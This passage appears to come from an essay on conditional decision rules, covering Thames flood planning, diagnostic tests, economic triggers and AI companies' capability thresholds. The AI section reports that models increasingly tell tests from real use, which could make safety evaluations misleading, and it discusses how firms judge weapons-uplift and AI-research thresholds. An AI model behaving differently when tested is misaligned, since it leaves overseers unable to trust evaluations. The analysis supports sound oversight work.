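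The choice of period matters just as much in real records. According to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review by the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, the sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency's earlier review of the same title gives 4.5 mm a year for 1999 to 2014. Over a 30-year building project, these rates add about 4, 11 and 14 cm. A planner can allow for this by calculating the trigger from a fast but plausible rate. Doing so creates a real chance of building too early, so the planner must weigh false alarms against misses, as with the river town's action threshold.

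### How the Thames plan has changed

London has followed a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier at Woolwich, which opened in 1984, closes when forecasters expect a tide to top the river walls upstream. It protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The plan assumes 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. It fixes how high the defences must be at each stage, and only the dates can change. The original deadlines were 2040 for raising the walls downstream of the barrier, 2065 for the walls upstream, 2070 for upgrading or replacing the barrier and 2100 for raising the upstream walls again.

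Staff check ten indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of people and properties at risk, and how often the barrier closes. The barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave engineers too little time for maintenance. Higher upstream walls let the barrier stay open on more tides. The climate news site Carbon Brief pointed out that raising them could therefore extend the barrier's useful life.

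The first review came in 2016, after the winter of 2013–14, when the barrier closed 50 times. Most of these closures were a response to heavy rain rather than the sea. Of the 43 that Carbon Brief had counted by 18 February 2014, 38 were to relieve river flooding. Carbon Brief also saw a steady increase in closures over the decades, whereas the Environment Agency found no trend and said it was too early to tell whether that winter was part of one. The agency's reading was defensible because the record was so erratic, but this also meant that the closure count could give little early warning. The agency left every deadline unchanged, although sea level was rising slightly faster than projected.

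The ten-year review changed much more. The agency adopted the highest sea-level scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many possible futures for the barrier, including storm surges, forecast errors and the cycles that make tides higher in some years than others. The peaks of these cycles could push closures past the limit well before the average trend would. Partly for this reason, the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050.

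The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also moved the deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040, but kept 2070 as the date by which the new or upgraded barrier must be working. In the formula, the planners kept the limit and raised the lead time from 20 years to 30, to allow for planning and approval. They raised the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15.

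Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reported that sea level was rising as the plan had anticipated, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because frequent use had strained it more than expected. A replacement could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. If it takes the full 30 years, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020.

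The Environment Agency says publicly that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. On 6 August 2026 it added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The official date is still 2070. If the officials are right, the sea-level indicator was accurate but the barrier's wear mattered more. Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the 1953 flood.

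### What waiting is worth

Cloke's criticism is fair when the lead time has run out. Before that, waiting can save a lot of money. Suppose a town must build a sea wall now and will learn later whether the sea is rising slowly or fast. A high wall costs 90 million. A low wall costs 60 million, but raising it later costs 70 million more. For an extra 5 million now, the town can build the low wall on wide foundations, which reduce the cost of raising it from 70 million to 30 million. The costs below are in millions.

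| Choice now | Slow rise | Fast rise | Expected cost if the chance of a fast rise is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Low wall | 60 | 130 | 81 |
| Low wall, wide foundations | 65 | 95 | 74 |

Waiting saves the town 16 million on average compared with building the high wall straight away. The wide foundations are the cheapest choice if the chance of a fast rise is anywhere between 12.5% and 83%, so the council does not need to know the exact probability. Waiting works only if the town detects a fast rise early enough to raise the wall. If the sea will top the low wall in 20 years, but the town needs 15 years to be sure of the trend and another ten to raise the wall, waiting leads to a flood.

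Selling the strip of land behind the wall for flats would also undo the advantage, because the wide foundations are useless without room to build on them. London faces this problem now. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including new barriers further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach and marshes that would store flood water. Until the agency chooses one, it needs rights to the land for all of them. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, and Greenwich Council's draft local plan already proposes taller buildings on the riverside near the present barrier.

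In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 it found that four of the seven options had very similar balances of costs and benefits. If it had given up the Gravesend site in 2012, it would have lost a serious candidate. But keeping every option open restricts development on land that other people want, so the agency plans to reassess the options by 2030.

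Planners can leave room for some distant needs without paying for them yet. The agency expects London to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks by 2120, whichever option it picks. Current projections do not justify the cost of building one now, so the agency plans to add the gates and locks later.

### Cutting back the branches

A plan with a separate instruction for every combination of events soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. The Thames reviews divide their ten indicators into 27 sub-indicators, which would give about 134 million combinations if each were yes-or-no. Planners should keep a branch only if it is likely enough to be worth preparing for and would change what they do.

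It is best to merge branches that call for the same action before deleting any for being improbable. If ten independent conditions each have a 50% chance, each of the 1,024 combinations has a probability of about 0.1%, so deleting every branch below 1% would delete the whole plan. Merging by action first leaves a handful of groups, whose combined probabilities are useful for deciding which to drop.

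The higher the stakes, the less likely a contingency has to be to justify preparation, as with the action threshold. A 2% chance of saving 100 million justifies more preparation than a 20% chance of saving 1 million. The planners can cover everything they cut with one fallback instruction, such as calling a meeting, as the river town did for a broken gauge.

Assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers developed for the US Army, helps planners find the branches that matter. They list the assumptions their plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during its lifetime. For each of these they choose a signpost (an indicator that would reveal the failure), a shaping action that makes failure less likely and a hedging action that prepares for it.

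The Thames plan's 2070 date depends on the barrier not wearing out early, so closures and reliability are the signposts. The agency intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods. This shaping action would reduce wear on the gates but increase the flood risk in parts of west London, where the agency says it will put other measures in place. Securing land downstream is the hedge. The date also depends on raising the upstream walls by 2050. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports doubts within the agency that this is feasible, given how many landowners it would involve. The number of riverside owners who have agreed to the work would be a useful signpost.

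Computers can do some of this search. Robust decision making, a RAND method, tests a plan against many possible futures and looks for what the bad ones have in common. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) names assumption-based planning as one of the method's ingredients. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling far more water, and it ignored climate change.

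RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures with different climates, import prices and success in carrying out the plan. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. Of the six factors the researchers varied, only three mattered: a drop in rainfall of at least 10%, at least 3% less rain soaking into the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. Costs rose sharply only if all three happened together. For this decision, the managers therefore needed to distinguish only between futures where all three happened and all other futures, instead of among the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no factors.

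The researchers then tested an adaptive version, with the same early investments and a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand. If the gap passed a set level, the managers would take corrective action. This reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30, and the agency chose a version with extra early investment that had 25. In the model, the managers always respond when the gap grows too wide, so these figures show how much the checks could help an agency that acts on them.

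### Do the futures need probabilities?

In robust decision making, "120 of 200" does not mean a 60% chance of failure. Supporters of the method argue that when experts cannot agree on the odds, or get them wrong, using a single set of probabilities leads to disputes over the forecast or to overconfidence. Marchau and colleagues report that many people think science cannot yet provide reliable probabilities for future climates. Others reply that if experts refuse to give probabilities, non-experts will make up worse ones.

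Another criticism is that choosing which futures to include already gives them weight. If RAND had added 200 wet futures in which the water plan did well, the failure rate would have dropped from 60% to 30% without any change in the plan or the climate.

A common test of robustness is regret, the cost of a choice in a given future minus the cost of the best choice for that future. The town's high sea wall has a regret of 30 million if the sea rises slowly, and the low one has a regret of 40 million if it rises fast. Wide foundations have a regret of 5 million in both cases. That is the smallest worst-case regret, so the council can choose them without estimating how likely each future is.

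The result changes if the council adds an extreme future, in which the sea tops every wall and causes 500 million in damage unless the town has built an outer barrier for 250 million. The worst-case regret is then 345 million for the wide foundations and 190 million for the outer barrier, so the test favours the barrier. On expected cost, the barrier would be worth building only if the extreme future had more than about a 34% chance, assuming a fast rise still has a 30% chance if the extreme future doesn't happen. By including this future and looking only at the worst case, the council acts as if the chance were that high, even if no member believes it.

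A careful analyst would ask what people would have to believe to prefer one option to another, as Lempert and colleagues recommend, rather than apply the test mechanically. For the outer barrier, the threshold is a 34% chance of the extreme future, so the council only has to judge whether the true chance is higher or lower.

When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, RAND researchers varied 17 factors and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption reversed that result. The researchers used a risk company's estimate of the chance of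 an attack as their reference point, and showed how far off that estimate could be before their conclusion changed.

Testing many futures therefore helps people find where a plan fails and agree on an action when they disagree about the odds. The Inland Empire agency won support for its plan even from customers who doubted climate change. Probabilities are better for deciding how much to spend on guarding against a danger, and they make it harder to base the plan on one frightening future. They are most reliable where there is a long record, as with seasonal river floods.

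Testing a plan for the Thames against possible futures can show that a decision in 2040 is early enough only if the present barrier lasts until 2070 or a new one takes less than 30 years to build. The test cannot show how much ministers should pay to start earlier. Spending £20 billion ten years sooner than necessary costs about £7 billion in interest at 3% a year, and whether that is worth paying depends on how likely the barrier is to wear out by 2060.

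## Acting when it is unclear whether the condition has been met

Many rules depend on a condition that nobody observes directly. For example, engineers can read the sea level from the gauge at Southend, but they have to infer wear on the Thames Barrier from inspections, which can miss faults. To apply such a rule, the people in charge need the probability that the condition holds, which a test result alone does not give them.

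### What a negative result is worth

Suppose the engineers at a storm barrier think there is a 20% chance that its gates are dangerously worn. Repairs cost 5 million and avert a loss of 100 million if the gates are dangerous, so the action threshold is a 5% chance of danger. The engineers run a test that wrongly reports danger in 10% of barriers with safe gates, and the result is negative.

Whether the engineers should still repair the gates depends on what share of dangerous barriers the test catches. Among 1,000 barriers in the same position, 200 would be dangerous and 800 sound, and the test would clear 720 of the sound ones. If it catches 90% of the dangerous ones, it clears the other 20, so 20 of the 740 barriers with a negative result are dangerous, or 2.7%. The engineers can then leave the gates alone. If it catches only 60%, it clears 80 dangerous barriers, so 80 of the 800 with a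 negative result are dangerous, or 10%. The engineers should then repair the gates despite the negative result.

In general, let p be the chance of danger before the test, s the share of real dangers that the test catches and f the share of sound cases in which it reports danger. Then

P(danger | negative) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the prior chance that the barrier's gates are dangerous is 20%, a negative result justifies doing nothing only if the test catches at least 81% of real dangers. That chance rises as the barrier ages, and once it passes about 32%, a negative result from even the better test no longer justifies doing nothing.

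The expected costs below are in millions per barrier.

| Plan | Test catches 90% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Repair whatever the result | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Repair only after a positive result | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Never repair | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The weaker test doesn't help with this decision, because the engineers should repair the gates whatever it shows. If they act on its result anyway, they pay almost twice as much as if they had never run it.

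Under a "cannot rule it out" rule, people act unless the evidence brings the probability of danger below the action threshold. Nobody can rule out danger completely, so the threshold must be a number, such as 5%. Without one, a cautious engineer would repair every gate and a hurried one would skip the repair after any negative result.

### Two economic indicators

Central banks have a similar problem, because some of the figures they rely on change long after the decision. Taylor's rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993, recommends an interest rate of

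2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

where the output gap is how far the economy is above or below what it can sustainably produce, in per cent. Nobody can measure that capacity directly. If inflation is 6% and officials think the economy is 6% below capacity, the rule gives an interest rate of 7%. If later data show that the gap was only 1%, the rate should have been 9.5%.

In 2001 Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, reconstructed the data that officials had at the time of each decision from 1987 to 1992. The rates that Taylor's rule recommended on those data differed considerably from the rates it gave on the revised data. In later work, Orphanides argued that officials in the 1970s greatly overestimated the economy's spare capacity, and that following the rule would therefore not have prevented that decade's inflation. One remedy he favoured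 was to respond to changes in the economy instead of estimates of its spare capacity, because economists can measure changes more reliably.

The Sahm indicator is a rule of this kind. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed in 2019 that the US government send money to households automatically in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Officials revise the unemployment rate very little, and the indicator had signalled all eight American recessions since 1970.

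Unemployment data met the trigger on 2 August 2024. The rate had been 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3% in the three latest months, an average of 4.13%, against a low of 3.60%. No recession began that year, and the economy grew by 2.8%. Sahm warned at the time that the signal might be false, because immigration had raised the number of people looking for work, which can raise unemployment without mass layoffs. Under Sahm's original proposal, the government would have started paying out about 0.7% of GDP, roughly 200 billion dollars, to stimulate an economy that was already growing.

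In this case the unemployment figures were accurate enough, but a rise in unemployment no longer meant quite what it had before. The earlier record was also weaker than it looked. A signal that is right 70% of the time has about a 6% chance of being right eight times in a row, and Sahm chose the half-point threshold already knowing when the first seven of those recessions had happened.

### If-then commitments for AI

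AI developers have no record to check against, because no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe they want to prevent. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) sets out a rule that many developers have adopted in some form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays releasing or even developing the model until they are. His main example of X, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model had this capability could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely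 to get hold of them.

Karnofsky hoped that people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt that it will ever arrive could both accept such a rule. The doubters would expect it to require little more than testing. This works only if the two sides can later agree on whether a model has the capability, which has turned out to be difficult.

The ideal test of whether an AI model could help ordinary people make and release a biological weapon would be to give them the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed. That is out of the question, so researchers can instead have volunteers do equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from dangerous, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Testers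 can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar questions.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could run in practice. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless, but no practical test could then show this, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. This is the same reasoning as with the weak barrier test. Karnofsky looked for capabilities with a "nontrivial" chance of causing a catastrophe costing over 100 billion dollars. If a model with the capability has a 1% chance of causing a 100 billion dollar catastrophe, the expected damage is 1 billion dollars. Safeguards that prevent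 this damage and cost 50 million dollars are then worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the model has the capability.

### What the companies' thresholds mean

Twenty companies have promised to publish safety frameworks, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by the end of 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

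Most of the companies with thresholds cover biological weapons, but they compare their models with different things:

| Developer | What a model must do to cross the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (first uplift level) | Help people with low or medium resources to do more harm at a severe scale | Having no generative AI |
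| Meta | Uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Everything else available |
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | Substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

The Anthropic entry comes from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. The other three entries come from METR's comparison.

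Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the tools of 2021, each better model counts as a bigger improvement. Under Meta's wording, a model may stay below the threshold because a rival has already released something similar, even if the two models are equally dangerous. Terms such as "meaningful" also leave the company to decide how much help is too much. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, which make the decision more predictable, but only if the benchmark measures the danger.

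*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, which is the figure that a "cannot rule it out" rule needs. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

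### When developers could not rule out a crossing

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping novices make weapons. Its tests had let it rule this out for earlier models, but not for this one. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, without definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because they could not rule out such help.

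The precaution was practical because it did not require a delay. Anthropic's safeguards include tighter security, filters that block dangerous requests, and exemptions from those filters for trusted users. Most customers could use the model much as before. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, whereas a pause in development would be far more disruptive and justify a much higher threshold for acting.

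Anthropic had also just made the required safeguards less demanding. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), a minor revision on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, along with all insiders working under pressure from a foreign state. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated of these state-compromised insiders. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows that observers need to watch whether a company changes what its policy requires, as well as whether it admits that the condition has been met.

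It then became unclear whether a second threshold, for AI that does AI research, had been met. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked, among other things, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

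### The commitments that changed

Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment but did not lower any existing safeguards. Some demanding measures, such as the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now plans its own measures separately and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

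Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Anthropic employee who led the policy rewrite admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. It had always kept the right to revise the policy. Readers of the post disagreed about whether Karnofsky's 2024 proposal had implied a unilateral pause.

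Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It has also made some promises that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. In a later update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. That freedom gives it a review point rather than a trigger, because it does not oblige the company to pause when a condition is met.

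OpenAI has also softened its rules. Under its first framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, OpenAI could not continue developing a model whose risk it still rated above "high" after adding safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. That version also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against one another's, their standards could weaken together.

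### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. For acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

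Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because better algorithms are only one source of progress, and finding them takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. The threshold in version 3.0 could have meant either, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates on simple assumptions that doubling progress means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research work. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would have met the threshold long before it reached a doubling of progress.

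In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

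These statements are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the threshold has been crossed can call a crossing plausible and still bet against it. A rule that requires action when a crossing is more likely than not would not apply at 30%, but one that requires action unless the chance is below 5% would. Anthropic's policy does not give the probability at which action is required.

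In November METR published a broader assessment based on internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the range is centred on two, the estimate alone implies about an even chance that the real figure is above the threshold. Cotra concluded on 6 November that the threshold "has already been crossed".

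Anthropic announced the same conclusion four days later, but on different grounds. In documents for its stock market listing, it said that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the documents changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. This does not contradict the announcement, which concerns Anthropic's future progress rather than that model.

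Acting on an expectation that the condition will be met makes sense here because measured progress lags behind the research that causes it, and safeguards take time to build. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it did not let METR discuss.

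Meeting the threshold also requires less of Anthropic than it once might have. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to test its models' behaviour and its own safeguards more thoroughly. It had started some of this work months earlier. None of it requires a pause. After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

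### Making a doubtful condition usable

One remedy is to use several indicators. Suppose the barrier engineers run two independent tests that each catch 60% of dangerous gates, and both are negative. The chance of danger falls to 4.7%, just low enough to leave the gates alone. The gain is smaller if the tests share blind spots. If the second test catches only 30% of the dangerous gates that the first missed, the chance is still 8%, and the engineers should repair the gates. AI tests probably share blind spots to a worrying degree. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could make every test in a set misleading at once. METR's staff could draw on many kinds of evidence at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of it as open to several interpretations.

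Early-warning levels, set below the true limit, allow for measurement error and give developers time to respond. Karnofsky recommends acting when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, instead of waiting until it is clearly present. It is hard to tell how near the capability is. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a sixfold margin in computing power before the danger level. A year later the company acknowledged that some of its tests were not designed to show such a margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. If progress now runs at twice the old rate, six months brings as much change as a year used to. As progress speeds up, the developer needs a wider margin or more frequent tests.

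Outside assessors can catch a company's errors, as METR did with the figure of 1.97, but how much they can tell the public depends on their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. In November METR had much wider access and the right to disclose any redactions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public therefore has a better-informed verdict but less of the evidence behind it. An independent trust with a role in Anthropic's governance can now request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to choose friendly ones.

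The most useful remedy is probably to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof, which matters more when the tests are worse. With the better barrier test, the chance of danger is 69% after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one, so an engineer who must prove the gates safe and one who must prove them dangerous reach the same decision. With the weaker test, the chances are 60% and 10%. If the engineers must prove danger before repairing, a negative result means no repair and an average cost of 9 million. If they must prove safety, they always repair, and the cost is 5 million.

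Anthropic's recommendations for the industry put this burden on developers, who "should make a strong argument" that their systems will not cause catastrophic harm. In its own plans, Anthropic expects to meet that standard for some risks, but it does not promise to stop if it fails. It has not said how strong an argument must be. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

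A company can also avoid the dispute by tying actions that take little effort to a condition that is easy to check. When Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models could automate research, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so work on a report could begin before anyone had established that a threshold had been crossed.

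Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action, and that nobody outside the AI companies can reliably confirm a crossing. They suggest that governments first build abilities that would help in many kinds of crisis. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities. This ranking is provisional because the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities. Still, a government could start building such abilities before anyone settles whether a particular model is dangerous.

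Legal enforcement could make companies apply their conditions more strictly, but it could also make them write vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law allows fines of up to 1 million dollars each time a large developer violates its own framework, but leaves unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company has broken a numerical threshold than one that uses words like "meaningful" or "as appropriate". Unless the law also requires measurable thresholds, vague ones are legally safer for the company.

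## Obtaining conditional probabilities from experts, models and AI forecasters

The river town can calculate its 77% from a record of past alerts and floods, but most of the conditions in the last two sections have no such record. For example, there is no record of how often ministers have replaced a Thames barrier after a bad inspection. In these cases, planners have to get the probabilities from experts, statistical models, AI forecasters or conditional markets, which return all bets if the condition does not occur.

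### Asking for the numbers and checking them

Suppose a planner wants to know how much a bad inspection would change the chance of a new barrier. A is "by 2030 engineers report that the barrier will wear out before 2060" and B is "by 2035 ministers approve a replacement". The direct method is to ask an expert for three probabilities: that of A, that of B if A happens, and that of B if it does not. Say the answers are 30%, 60% and 20%. Together they fix the overall probability of B:

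P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%

If the expert separately puts the chance of a replacement at 50%, at least one of the four answers has to change. To keep the 50% by changing only one other answer, the expert could raise the chance of a bad report from 30% to 75%, or the chance of a replacement without one from 20% to 46%. Changing only the 60% chance of a replacement after a bad report would not work, because it would have to rise to 120%. The expert may have had other reasons for a replacement in mind when saying 50%, such as a faster rise in sea level, and forgotten them when saying 20%.

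Statisticians call answers coherent if they are consistent with one another. This is a weak test, since an expert can pass it with four numbers that are all badly wrong. It is still worth applying because it takes almost no effort and doesn't require waiting until 2035.

The planner could also ask the expert to divide 100 chances among the four possible combinations:

| | Replacement approved | Not approved | Total |
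|---|---|---|---|
| Bad report | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No bad report | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The planner then calculates the conditional probabilities, such as 18/30 = 60%. The expert can't contradict the overall figure, because it is a column total. The method works badly for unlikely conditions. If a bad report had a 2% chance, an expert who filled in whole numbers could put the chance of approval after a bad report only at 0%, 50% or 100%.

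### How well people judge the link between events

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, ran two experiments to see which of six ways of asking people about dependence works best. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, reports that the participants were MBA students with some training in statistics, who judged relationships with known answers, such as those between height and weight or between share prices and stock indices.

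The most accurate method was to ask directly for a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. Participants also found this method the easiest, and it did not produce mathematical contradictions in their answers. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy and among the worst for coherence.

This is awkward, because a rule needs a conditional probability. A planner can convert a correlation into one only by assuming a shape for the relationship. If both quantities follow the usual bell-shaped pattern jointly and have correlation r, the chance that one is above its median, given that the other is, equals

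1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 67%, and 0.8 gives 80%. But rules are mostly about extremes, where the assumed shape matters much more. Two pairs of rivers can have the same correlation even though one pair often floods together and the other rarely does. For a rule about floods, asking about floods directly is probably better than asking for a correlation, despite the students' results.

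Later work gives some evidence that conditional questions can be improved. Werner and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which people gave much better answers when given a joint probability table like the one above. In a 2010 comparison of five techniques, the most accurate was to ask people how their estimate of one quantity would change if another turned out higher than expected. That is also a conditional question, but about an amount instead of a probability. These are small experiments on familiar quantities, and the results may not carry over to an engineer judging a barrier.

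Averaging is a safer recommendation. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy, and Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts helps too, though each added expert helps less than the one before.

People also confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A). A drier town than ours might flood in one season out of 50, with the same siren and with barriers that cost and save the same amounts. The siren sounds before 80% of floods and in 10% of dry seasons. An official who mistakes the 80% for the chance of a flood after an alert will put up the barriers after every alert. The actual chance is 14%, and the town loses an average of 3.9 million each time it puts them up.

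*Eliciting multivariate uncertainty*, a chapter by some of the same researchers as the review, reports that medical experts often make this mistake with test results, and offers several explanations. A positive test resembles having the disease, so the two probabilities feel interchangeable. "People with the disease" may also come to mind more easily as a group than "people who test positive". Finally, the doctor sees the result before learning about the disease that came first, which makes cause and effect easy to confuse.

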